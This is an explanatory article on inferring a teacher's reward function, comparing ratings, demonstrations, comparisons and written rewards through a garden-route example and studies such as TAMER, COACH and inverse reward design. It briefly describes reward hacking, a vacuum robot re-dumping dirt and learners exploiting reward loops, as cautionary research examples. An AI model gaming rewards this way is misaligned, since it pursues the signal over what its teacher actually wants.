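# Inferring a reward function from a human teacher: rewards, demonstrations and explanations compared

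## The problem: inferring what a teacher values

In reward inference, a learner uses what a person, the teacher, does or says to work out how good different outcomes are for that person. The learner is a robot or program that will later act on the teacher's behalf. It looks for a reward function, a rule that gives each state, action or course of action a number according to how good it is for the teacher. Teachers can give numerical rewards, demonstrate the task, or explain what matters and why. When the learner infers the reward from behaviour it assumes is approximately optimal for that reward, researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

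Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. It is called inverse because in ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and a program finds by trial and error the behaviour that earns the most reward.

### Why infer a reward instead of writing it down

Some tasks have an obvious reward that nobody needs to infer. In chess, it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which most people can do but for which no one has a ready reward formula.

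Driving is the classic example of a task whose reward function is hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list what a highway driver must balance: a safe following distance, space from the kerb, a lot of space from any pedestrian, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. A reward function needs an exact weight for each item. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could specify those weights with any confidence. They report that engineers tend to adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. This adjustment matters because a plausible reward can produce absurd behaviour. In a well-known textbook example, a vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt earns the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

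It is often easier to demonstrate a task than to specify a reward function for it. Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving, which people teach by demonstrating it rather than by stating a reward function. The same approach works at very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery when choosing a route. The resulting reward function had 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of IRL.

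### Where the idea came from

People studied how to infer a reward function from behaviour before the problem was called inverse reinforcement learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), trace it to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone observing an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of the cost function it minimises. Economists, who came to the problem separately and call it dynamic discrete choice, estimate people's preferences from their decisions over time, mostly to predict how they would respond to an untried policy, such as a much lower tax on new cars in Denmark.

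Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 1998. According to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Russell had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, where nobody can observe the rewards directly. Russell also argued that a reward function transfers to new circumstances better than a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each state. For example, if someone moves a garden shed, the rule "turn left at the shed" stops working, but a dislike of trampled flowers still applies.

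Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also found that many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, a problem that has occupied the field since. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case. If every state earns zero reward, every policy is optimal, so the all-zero reward explains any behaviour. Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards that make the observed behaviour look clearly better than the alternatives, but the reward this selects may not be the teacher's.

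### States, policies and feature counts

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a task as a series of states with a choice of action in each. It has six parts: a set of states; a set of actions; the probability that each action leads from one state to another; a distribution over starting states; a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less; and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In IRL the learner usually knows every part except R.

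A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total discounted reward it earns on average: V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ)], where sₜ is the state at time t.

Many methods assume that the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of a state or a course of action, such as minutes taken. The reward for a state s is R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ is the list of features and w is the list of fixed weights that set how much each feature counts. The teacher's true weights are w*.

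Linearity pays off in the value of a policy. Since the weights do not change from one moment to the next, they come out of the sum:

V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The list μ(π) holds the policy's feature counts, which are the average amounts of each feature it collects, with later amounts discounted. Abbeel and Ng call these feature expectations. Suppose a path takes three minutes and crosses a metre of mud in each of the first two. With γ = 0.9, it collects 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 of mud and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 of time. Nothing else about the path affects its value. Two policies with the same feature counts are equally good under every set of weights, so a teacher who picks one over the other reveals nothing about w.

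### A garden with three routes

In this example, a robot carries tools across a garden by one of three routes. Three features describe each route: metres of mud, flower beds crossed, and minutes taken. The trips are short, so there is no discounting (γ = 1), and each feature is a total over the whole route. The teacher is the gardener, whose weights on these features are w* = (−2, −5, −1).

| Route | Metres of mud | Flower beds crossed | Minutes | Reward under w* |
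|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the long way round | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| B, through the mud | 2 | 0 | 3 | −7 |
| C, across the flowers | 0 | 1 | 2 | −7 |

All three weights are negative, so we define a feature's cost as minus its weight. For the gardener, the cost is 2 per metre of mud, 5 per flower bed crossed and 1 per minute. The gardener would therefore walk up to two extra minutes to avoid a metre of mud and up to five to avoid crossing a flower bed. The robot can measure each route's features but does not know their costs, which we call m for mud, f for flower beds and t for time.

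The gardener can help in three ways. The first is to give a rating, or numerical reward, which is a number for a state, an action or a course of action. If the gardener rates route B at −7, the robot learns that 2m + 3t = 7. The intended penalties for mud (m = 2) and time (t = 1) satisfy this equation, but so do m = 0.5 and t = 2. The rating gives no information about flower beds, because route B crosses none.

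A demonstration is an action, or a sequence of actions, that the teacher performs for the learner to observe. Here, the gardener walks route A. The robot sees the gardener take the long way round even though routes B and C were available, but it receives no numbers.

An explanation is a statement about the reasons for a choice or a reward. It may identify which features matter, whether they are good or bad, or how much they matter. The gardener might say, "I go round because crossing a flower bed is as bad as five more minutes of walking." Taken literally, this implies that f = 5t but gives no information about mud.

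### Reward-rational choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a single model that covers numerical rewards, demonstrated walks and sentences of explanation, different as they look, along with many other kinds of feedback. In this model, the teacher always picks one option from a set because it is approximately the best one for the intended reward. To use the model, a learner has to decide what the options were and what reward each one stands for.

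"Approximately" gets an exact meaning. The probability that the teacher picks option c is proportional to the exponential of its reward times a number β:

P(c | w) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′)), with the sum running over all the options c′

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option. In the garden, the rewards for routes A, B and C are −6, −7 and −7. Route A's reward is higher by 1, so at β = 1 the probabilities are in the ratio 1 : 0.37 : 0.37. The gardener takes A about 58% of the time, and B and C about 21% each. At β = 0 the gardener chooses at random, taking each route a third of the time. At β = 3 the gardener takes A about 91% of the time.

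Only differences in reward affect these probabilities, and β always appears multiplied by the reward. A careless gardener with strong preferences (large weights, small β) therefore behaves exactly like a careful one with mild preferences. Route choices alone cannot distinguish the two, so anyone inferring weights from them has to fix the scale by convention, for example by setting the penalty per minute to 1.

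Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that two different accounts of human choice both lead to the exponential rule. Economists assume that people always take the option they like best, but that each option also carries a random bonus or penalty that the observer cannot see. If these shocks have a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the exponential rule follows. Machine-learning researchers assume instead that people value some variety in their own choices and give up a little reward for it. When the scales are matched, the two accounts predict identical behaviour, so no number of observed choices could show which is true.

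Jeon and colleagues add a third derivation, from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. If the learner assumes only that the teacher's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average, the least committal distribution is again the exponential one, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. The gardener at β = 1 falls short by 0.42 on average, and a gardener choosing at random by 0.67. A teacher who does worse than chance has a negative β.

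### What a sentence stands for

The formula needs a reward for every option, but a sentence has no reward. Jeon and colleagues therefore use a grounding function, which maps each option to a behaviour or to a probability distribution over behaviours. A demonstrated route simply maps to itself, and they map an instruction to the set of behaviours consistent with its words, all equally likely.

"Keep off the flower beds" allows routes A and B, so its reward is the average of −6 and −7, which is −6.5. Suppose the gardener could also have said "Keep out of the mud" (A or C, also −6.5) or "Be back within four minutes" (B or C, −7). At β = 1, the gardener gives each of the first two instructions about 38% of the time and the third about 23%. The instruction is evidence about the weights, just as a walk is, and what it shows depends on which other instructions the gardener could have given.

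Other signals need different groundings. A person with an off switch can turn the robot off or do nothing. Jeon and colleagues ground turning it off in the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing in the path the robot was about to take. They ground a reward of +1 in what the robot did and a reward of −1 in what the person had expected it to do, because experiments have found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations.

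The gardener's remark about five more minutes fits less neatly because it describes the weights, not a set of routes. The robot can accept the remark as an equation, or it can ground it in the behaviour that would result from following it, as Jeon and colleagues do with a reward function written by a designer.

### From a choice to beliefs about weights

The model runs from weights to choices, and the learner has to go the other way. Bayes' rule does this. The learner starts with a prior probability P(w) for each candidate set of weights, multiplies it by the probability that a teacher with those weights would have made the observed choice, and rescales so that everything sums to one:

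P(w | c) ∝ P(c | w)·P(w)

Say the robot considers two possibilities: the gardener has the weights (−2, −5, −1), or minds mud half as much and has the weights (−1, −5, −1). It starts with a 50% belief in each. Under the second set, route B scores best, at −5, and at β = 1 a gardener with those weights takes route A only 24% of the time, compared with 58% for a gardener with the first set. When the robot sees the gardener walk route A, its belief in the first set rises to 0.58/(0.58 + 0.24), or about 70%. A second walk along A raises it to 85%. If the gardener had walked through the mud on the first day instead, the robot's belief in the first set would have fallen to 24%.

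With more features and a continuous range of weights, the rescaling step quickly becomes too slow to compute exactly. Practical methods approximate it or find only the single set of weights that makes the observed choices most probable.

As β grows, the probability of any option but the best goes to zero, and the sums give way to plain inequalities. A perfectly reliable gardener who walks A has shown that A is at least as good as B and at least as good as C:

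−6t ≥ −2m − 3t, so m ≥ 1.5t
−6t ≥ −f − 2t, so f ≥ 4t

A metre of mud carries a penalty of at least a minute and a half, and a flower bed at least four minutes. The intended penalties of 2 and 5 satisfy both conditions, as do many others. The feasible set contains all the weights that agree with everything the teacher has provided so far. When rewards are linear, each inequality is a flat cut through the space of weights, and the learner keeps the weights on one side. The next table shows the cuts for three signals in the garden. The comparison in its first row is the teacher's statement that one of two courses of action is better.

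| Signal | Options the teacher had | What a perfectly reliable choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: "A is better than B" | A, B | m ≥ 1.5t |
| Demonstration: walks A | A, B, C | m ≥ 1.5t and f ≥ 4t |
| Instruction: "Keep off the flower beds" | the three instructions above | f ≥ 2m + t and f ≥ 4t |

Inequalities are easy to work with, but they assume that the gardener always takes the best path. Suppose the gardener chooses with β = 1, and the robot watches one walk along A and one along C. The robot infers f ≥ 4t from the first walk and f ≤ 4t from the second, so it wrongly concludes that crossing a flower bed is exactly as bad as four minutes of walking. Bayes' rule does nearly as badly if the robot sets β too high. At β = 5, a single walk through the mud would leave the robot more than 99% sure of the wrong one of its two candidates, and the gardener goes through the mud about one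 time in five.

A robot can also infer the wrong reward if it is mistaken about the teacher's options. If a fence had blocked route B that morning, the walk along A would be no evidence about mud, but a robot unaware of the fence would still infer m ≥ 1.5t. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for every signal whose options stay implicit. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue more generally that the real relation between what people want and what they do is too complicated for any simple model to capture, so a learner that relies on one will always have it somewhat wrong. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, note some of the ways in which people depart from any such formula: they give noisy data, lean towards positive rewards, and get tired. The β model is best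 used to compare signals under the same assumptions about the teacher, and experiments are needed to measure how far a particular teacher departs from it.

### Three measures of success

Comparing signals also requires measuring how well a learner has done, and the three common measures often give conflicting results. The most direct is the distance between the inferred weights and the intended ones. The second is the size of the feasible set, the set of rewards still consistent with the teacher's input. The third is regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the intended one.

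The first problem with distance is that it depends on scale. Multiplying the gardener's weights by ten puts them far from w*, but every choice stays the same. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also gives the opposite case, in which a reward function scaled down almost to zero is arbitrarily close to its negative, even though the two rank all behaviour in opposite orders.

Fixing the scale removes those two cases but not the problem. With the weight on a minute fixed at −1, one robot infers the weights (−1.4, −5, −1) and another infers (−6, −15, −1). Each robot chooses a route in the home garden and then in a second garden, which has only two paths. One path has a metre of mud and takes two minutes, and the other is dry and takes six.

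| Inferred weights | Distance from w* | Regret at home | Regret in the second garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.4, −5, −1) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| (−6, −15, −1) | 10.8 | 0 | 2 |

The first robot's estimate is close to the truth but just on the wrong side of m = 1.5t, so at home it goes through the mud. The second robot gives mud and flowers three times their true weight and still gets the home garden right by a wide margin. In the second garden, however, it takes a four-minute detour to avoid a metre of mud that the gardener would have accepted. Regret depends on where it is measured, and for a learner that will face new tasks, what matters is its regret in situations the teacher never covered.

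The size of the feasible set can be a misleading measure of how well the robot will choose. After one perfectly reliable walk along A, the set is enormous, containing every mud cost from 1.5 upwards combined with every flower-bed cost from 4 upwards. But none of these weights makes another route better than A, so the regret at home is zero. The remark about five more minutes fixes f = 5 exactly. With the minute as the unit, this leaves a line, which has no area but includes mud costs below 1.5, under which the robot would choose route B. Volume alone is therefore not enough. In an experiment on small grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues tracked both the volume of the feasible set and its diameter, the greatest distance between any two of its members, along with the average and maximum regret in held-out test worlds. Even a set that is small on both measures can exclude the intended weights if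 the assumptions behind it are wrong. When the robot took one walk along A and one along C at face value, its feasible set had zero volume and did not contain the intended weights.

Some researchers compare behaviour directly by counting how often the learner's action matches the teacher's. Arora and Doshi object that one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin a task while barely changing the count, and they recommend measuring the loss in value, or regret, instead. Computing regret requires knowing the intended reward, which restricts it to experiments. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues also observe in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that when a system trained on an inferred reward behaves badly, the inference or the training may have failed, and regret combines the two errors.

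Two groups have tried to define a distance between reward functions that predicts regret. Gleave and colleagues define one that ignores differences that never change the optimal behaviour, and prove that it bounds the regret of optimal policies even when the effects of actions change. Skalse and colleagues object that a guarantee for optimal policies is too narrow, since real systems seldom reach the optimum. Their own distances assume that the effects of actions in a given environment are known, and give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret for both optimal and suboptimal policies.

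Amin, Jiang and Singh count how often a person has to correct the learner, which is closer to a user's experience. Their learner performs a series of tasks for the person, who gives a demonstration whenever it acts suboptimally. This count treats a wasted minute and a trampled flower bed as equally bad, whereas regret weights each mistake by how much it matters to the gardener.

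## Numerical rewards from a teacher

If the reward is linear, each rating gives the robot a linear equation in the weights, and with enough ratings it can solve for them. This works only if the gardener's numbers are rewards, and experiments with human teachers cast doubt on that.

### Solving for the weights

Suppose the gardener rates route A at −6 and routes B and C at −7 each. Written as costs, the ratings are:

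6t = 6
2m + 3t = 7
f + 2t = 7

The first equation gives t = 1, and the other two then give m = 2 and f = 5. These are the gardener's exact weights, including their scale, which route choices do not determine. A gardener with weights ten times as large would have answered −60, −70 and −70.

In general, the robot needs as many ratings as there are features, and the rated items must be linearly independent, meaning that no item's features are a weighted sum of the others'. Rating a fourth route with two metres of mud and nine minutes of walking would add no information, because its features are the sum of A's and B's and the robot can already predict a rating of −13. A hundred ratings of dry routes that avoid the flower beds would determine only the penalty per minute of walking.

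The zero of the scale can also be unknown. If the gardener gives marks out of ten, each mark is the reward plus an unknown constant, so three routes are no longer enough. Adding the fourth route lets us find the constant, which is the sum of the marks for A and B minus the mark for the fourth route.

### Ratings with errors

People do not give exact numbers. Let r be the list of ratings, Φ a table with one row of features for each rated route, and ε the list of errors, so that r = Φw + ε. The standard estimate is least squares, which picks the weights that make the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings as small as possible in total:

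ŵ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀr

If the errors are independent, average zero and have the same standard deviation σ, the covariance of the estimate is σ²(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹. The square roots of its diagonal entries are the standard errors of the weights. They depend on which routes the gardener rates and not on the answers, so the robot can work them out before asking. For one rating of each route and σ = 1, they are:

| Cost | How the robot obtains it | Standard error |
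|---|---|---|
| Minute (t) | cost of A, divided by 6 | 0.17 |
| Metre of mud (m) | cost of B minus 3t, divided by 2 | 0.56 |
| Flower bed (f) | cost of C minus 2t | 1.05 |

Route A's only feature is its six minutes of travel, so the robot divides any error in the route's rating by six. Route B has two metres of mud, so the robot halves any error in its rating, but the mud estimate also includes some of the error in t. Route C crosses only one flower bed, so the flower-bed estimate includes the full error in the route's rating.

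Repeating the ratings n times divides every standard error by √n. The gardener would need 40 rounds of ratings to pin down the penalty for a flower bed as precisely as one round pins down the penalty for a minute. Choosing better routes requires far fewer ratings. If the gardener rated a two-minute route across four flower beds instead of route C, the standard error for a flower bed would drop to 0.26 after one round.

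Errors of this size can make the robot choose the wrong route. After one round, the fitted weights reproduce the three ratings exactly, so the robot takes whichever route the teacher rated highest. With σ = 1, that is the wrong route about 37% of the time. Averaging four rounds cuts this to about 13%.

### Reward, value or advantage

When a task has several steps, a teacher who gives a number for one of them could mean different things. Suppose the robot usually goes through the mud, and today it sets off along route A. The gardener watches the first minute and gives a number. If it is the reward for that minute alone, it should be −1. It could also be the action value, written Q, which is the total reward from this action and everything that follows. That would be −6. Or it could be the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the robot's usual behaviour:

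advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of carrying on as usual from state s. For a robot that usually takes route B, the advantage of setting off along A is −6 − (−7) = +1.

With a linear reward, all three readings still lead to linear equations. Only the features that go with the number change.

| Reading | Gardener's number | Mud, beds, minutes | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the step | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | t = 1 |
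| Action value | −6 | 0, 0, 6 | 6t = 6 |
| Advantage over route B | +1 | −2, 0, 3 | 2m − 3t = 1 |

A robot that knows how to interpret the teacher's numbers can therefore still use least squares. The risk is matching a number with the wrong features.

### How people use rewards

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people who teach with rewards intend the learner to maximise them. The test relies on positive reward cycles, which are loops that return the learner to its starting point with a net gain. Suppose an owner gives a dog a biscuit for every step along a path towards the house. A dog that treats each biscuit as a sign that the step was right learns the way in. A dog that wants as many biscuits as possible walks up and down the path and never goes inside. Someone teaching the second kind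 of dog would have to avoid creating such loops.

In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 single moves on a three-by-three grid with a path and a garden. A different cartoon dog made each move, and the scale ran from a mild electric shock through scolding and praise to treats. Participants also said which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would find worthwhile, so the researchers could identify loops that the teachers would expect a dog to like. The ratings from 36 of the 39 people created at least one such loop. A six-step loop up the path and back through the garden earned an average total of +1.20, with each response scored from −1 to +1.

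Rating isolated moves is an odd way to teach, so further experiments followed one dog as it improved. Teachers reduced their rewards, but slowly. After two perfect days, the six-step loop still earned +0.67. After seven, it earned +0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero, although teachers still rewarded individual correct steps.

In the most direct test, people taught learning programs that responded to them. In three studies of 180 people each, each participant trained one of six programs. Four maximised reward, and two treated feedback as evidence about which actions were correct. People could teach all six to stay on the path, but they were more successful at teaching the whole task to the two that treated feedback as evidence. Among the reward maximisers, the programs that planned ahead were harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at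 finding the loops. Participants did not give the reward maximisers smaller rewards for the intermediate steps. The results were similar when the learner was a cartoon child.

An earlier thesis, Ho's *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, reported that teachers do adapt if the program never acts at random. Some participants said they noticed that the dog was chasing rewards, and rewards for intermediate steps fell before the first perfect run. But that analysis included only teachers who achieved a perfect run, which favours those who had adapted. The later study compared everyone and found little sign of adaptation. Some people can probably work out what a reward-maximising learner is doing, but a designer should not rely on this.

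Teachers also use rewards to mean different things. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any move onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house. A learner that treated every reward as the sign of a correct move would misinterpret the second group's rewards.

People also use rewards to suggest what the learner should do next. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated kitchen robot to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative messages, which they could attach to particular objects. Although the instructions described these messages as feedback, 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up next. A learner that treats such a reward as feedback on its previous action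 associates the reward with the wrong features.

On average, 69.8% of the rewards in the kitchen were positive, and most participants gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, before the robot was behaving correctly. If this bias is constant, the learner can treat the zero point of the reward scale as unknown and estimate it. But Thomaz and colleagues found that people also gave rewards more often as training went on, apparently because they saw their feedback working, so their pattern of rewards was not constant.

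The same view of punishment appears when the recipient is a person. Mott and Solomon (2025) found that laypeople think different types of punishment send different messages. When recipients were mistaken about which type they had received, people's predictions of the recipients' future behaviour depended on the type the recipients believed they had received, not the type they had actually received.

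### TAMER and COACH

Two families of algorithms start from the idea that human feedback is not a reward. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). They argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before judging it, so the learner does not need to add up future feedback. It fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's feedback for each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest prediction. After each response, it moves the prediction towards the number it received. It ignores silence, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention. Knox, Taylor and Stone, in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, explicitly state the assumption that human feedback is more like a noisy,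 slightly delayed action value than a reward.

Numerical rewards from a teacher make learning fast. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) reports that in an early test on Tetris, a program trained this way learned to clear more than 50 lines on average by its third game, ten times faster than the best programs that learned on their own.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people's feedback on a given action in a given state depends on how the learner behaved earlier, contrary to TAMER's assumption that it stays roughly the same. The researchers told participants that a virtual dog was already bad, alright or good at walking to a goal without crossing green cells, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same "alright" route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants' average rating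 for its first step was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the advantage is a good model of human feedback. It explains why people praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticise it later, and why they praise an action less once it becomes a habit. The model fits less well for the dog that was already alright. Its step was no better or worse than usual, so the advantage was about zero, yet people rated the step clearly negative. They may have been comparing the dog with what they wanted as well as with what it had done before.

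Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each piece of feedback f as an estimate of the advantage. It adjusts the parameters θ of the policy by

Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

where α sets the size of the step. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. If the trainer's numbers really are advantages, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it.

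On a wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. In one test, the researchers gave TAMER many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and then a single reward for doing so when a cylinder was also in view. The single reward lowered TAMER's estimate for staying still, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action. The comparison is merely suggestive, because the only trainer was a co-author who knew how COACH worked.

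Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH can behave suboptimally whether the trainer gives rewards, advantages or judgements about the right policy. They proved that a modified version converges for all three kinds of feedback. The timing of feedback also matters. The wheeled robot applied feedback to what it had been doing 0.2 seconds earlier, whereas in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) a delay of just over a second worked for a different task and different trainers.

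TAMER learns which actions earn approval and COACH learns a policy, but neither recovers the gardener's weights. If someone plants a new flower bed across route A, neither algorithm has a weight for flower beds to apply to it. To infer the weights from the same feedback, a learner has to use the earlier equations and choose the right interpretation of the feedback.

### What a misreading costs

Suppose the robot already takes route A and the gardener rates the routes relative to it, giving 0 to A, −1 to B and −1 to C. A robot that treats these ratings as rewards solves 6t = 0, 2m + 3t = 1 and f + 2t = 1. It gets t = 0, m = 0.5 and f = 1, and so concludes that there is no penalty for time.

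At home, the mistake has no visible effect because the robot still takes route A. In the second garden, it chooses the dry six-minute path over the muddy two-minute one and loses 2 in reward. It would still avoid that metre of mud if the dry path took an hour.

Read correctly, the numbers give only differences between routes:

2m − 3t = 1, so m = (1 + 3t)/2
f − 4t = 1, so f = 1 + 4t

This is a one-parameter family of weights. The true weights have t = 1, and the mistaken robot has picked t = 0. A robot that reads the numbers correctly leaves t undetermined, but it can work out that the muddy path is better in the second garden whenever t is above 0.2. If the gardener then tells it the weight for a minute, it can determine all three weights.

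The mistake is worse if the robot usually walks through the mud and the gardener rates the routes relative to B. The ratings are then +1, 0 and 0. If the robot treats them as rewards, it infers that each minute of walking earns 1/6, so it would do best never to arrive. This is the same problem as with the dog that walks up and down the path.

The opposite mistake, treating genuine rewards as relative, is much less serious because the robot loses one equation, which a suitable fourth route can replace. A cautious learner should therefore include the teacher's reference point as an unknown in its equations. That is enough if the reference point stays fixed, but the virtual dog experiment suggests that it moves as the learner improves.

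### Comparisons instead of numbers

Asking which of two routes is better avoids the problem of where to put zero. The gardener prefers A to B whether the ratings would have been −6 and −7 or 0 and −1. A gardener who has grown stricter since yesterday may give lower ratings, but both drop by the same amount, so the comparison stays the same.

The usual model of noisy comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the exponential choice rule with only two options:

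P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·w·(φ(A) − φ(B))))

At β = 1, the gardener prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C half the time. The learner finds the weights that make the observed answers most probable, which amounts to logistic regression on the differences in features.

Comparisons are coarser than ratings because each has only two possible answers and so carries at most one bit of information. Suppose the gardener is perfectly reliable, and the robot must place each of two ratios, mud to minutes and flower beds to minutes, in one of a hundred intervals. There are 10,000 combinations, so the robot needs at least 14 comparisons, however well it chooses them.

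For noisy answers, the standard theory of logistic regression gives an approximate bound when the number of comparisons n is large. The average squared error in the predicted reward differences is at most about

d / (n·β²·κ)

where d is the number of independent directions in which the compared items differ. For each pair, let p be the probability that the teacher prefers the first item. Then κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the pairs. The typical error shrinks with √(d/n), as it does for ratings. But κ falls exponentially as the gap in reward grows. At β = 1, p(1 − p) is 0.25 for two equally good routes, 0.20 for a gap of 1 and 0.00005 for a gap of 10. If one route is obviously better, the answer reveals almost nothing about how much better it is.

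In the garden, d is 2. With β = 1, about 41 comparisons are enough for the robot to predict the differences between routes with a typical error of 0.5. With σ = 1, it would need eight rounds of ratings, or 24 numbers, for the same accuracy. Even unlimited comparisons of the three routes would leave the same one-parameter family of possible reward functions as the relative ratings, so the robot would again need a fourth route.

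### A written reward function as evidence

A teacher can also write down the whole reward function, but people write rewards with particular situations in mind, so a robot may still have to infer what the teacher wants in other situations. Suppose the gardener writes a reward for a vegetable plot that has only routes A and B and no flower beds, putting −2 on mud and −1 on minutes and leaving flower beds at 0. In the home garden, route C then scores −2, the best of the three, and a robot that takes the written reward literally walks across the flowers.

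Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward, which they call a proxy, as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer is likely to write a proxy w̃ if it leads to behaviour that is good under the true weights in the environment the designer had in mind:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β·w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists the feature counts the robot would collect by following the proxy in that environment. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over the true weights. Calculating this distribution exactly is rarely practical, because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every proxy the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by sampling some of those proxies or by proceeding as if the designer had given about β demonstrations of the behaviour the proxy produces.

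In the vegetable plot, every possible weight on flower beds leads to the same behaviour, so the written 0 gives no evidence about that weight and the robot keeps its initial range. If that range allows a penalty of up to 10 for a bed, and each minute carries a penalty of 1, route C could score as low as −12, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes route A.

The robot also learns little more from the written −2 on mud than it would from seeing someone walk along A, because any mud penalty above 1.5 sends it along A in the plot. Treating the number this way is sensible if the gardener adjusted the weights until the robot behaved well, as Abbeel and Ng say engineers do. But it discards good information if the gardener carefully weighed mud against minutes.

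The experiments used a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's map had only dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that followed the proxy reward literally often walked into the lava, while one that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned for the worst case mostly avoided it. The second method worked even when the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings and no lava detector, but it worked less well when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the familiar terrains. The researchers generated the proxy rewards themselves, without human participants, and they list systematic human errors and studies with human designers as future work.

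A drawback of planning for the worst is that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. This kind of planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which route has the best worst case, even though it never changes which route has the highest expected reward. In a preliminary test, measuring rewards against the average features of the designer's map worked best.

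The designer's possible proxies need not cover everything the designer cares about. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explicitly allows the true rewards and the proxies to come from different sets, so the gardener's proxy can cover only mud and minutes while the true reward includes flowers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the proxy as a random draw that depends on the true reward, but assumes that the proxy is independent of the agent's environment given the true reward. Inverse reward design depends on knowing which environment the designer had in mind. If the robot wrongly believed the gardener was thinking of the home garden, it would take the 0 on flower beds as evidence that the gardener does not mind crossing them.

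Designers can also write a separate reward for each environment, so they don't have to find one that works everywhere. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines these proxies by assuming that each depends only on the true reward and its own environment, so the learner can multiply their probabilities. If the gardener wrote a second reward for a plot with only routes A and C, and it led the robot to take A, the robot would learn that avoiding a flower bed is probably worth at least four minutes. The two proxies together would give roughly the same two inequalities as watching the gardener walk route A at home.

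## How demonstrated actions reveal weights

A demonstration gives the robot only an inequality for each option the teacher passed over, whereas a rating gives it an equation. If a perfectly reliable gardener walks along A, the robot gets two inequalities, m ≥ 1.5t and f ≥ 4t. In a garden with twenty routes, one walk would give it 19 inequalities, but many would be redundant and none would reveal the scale of the weights.

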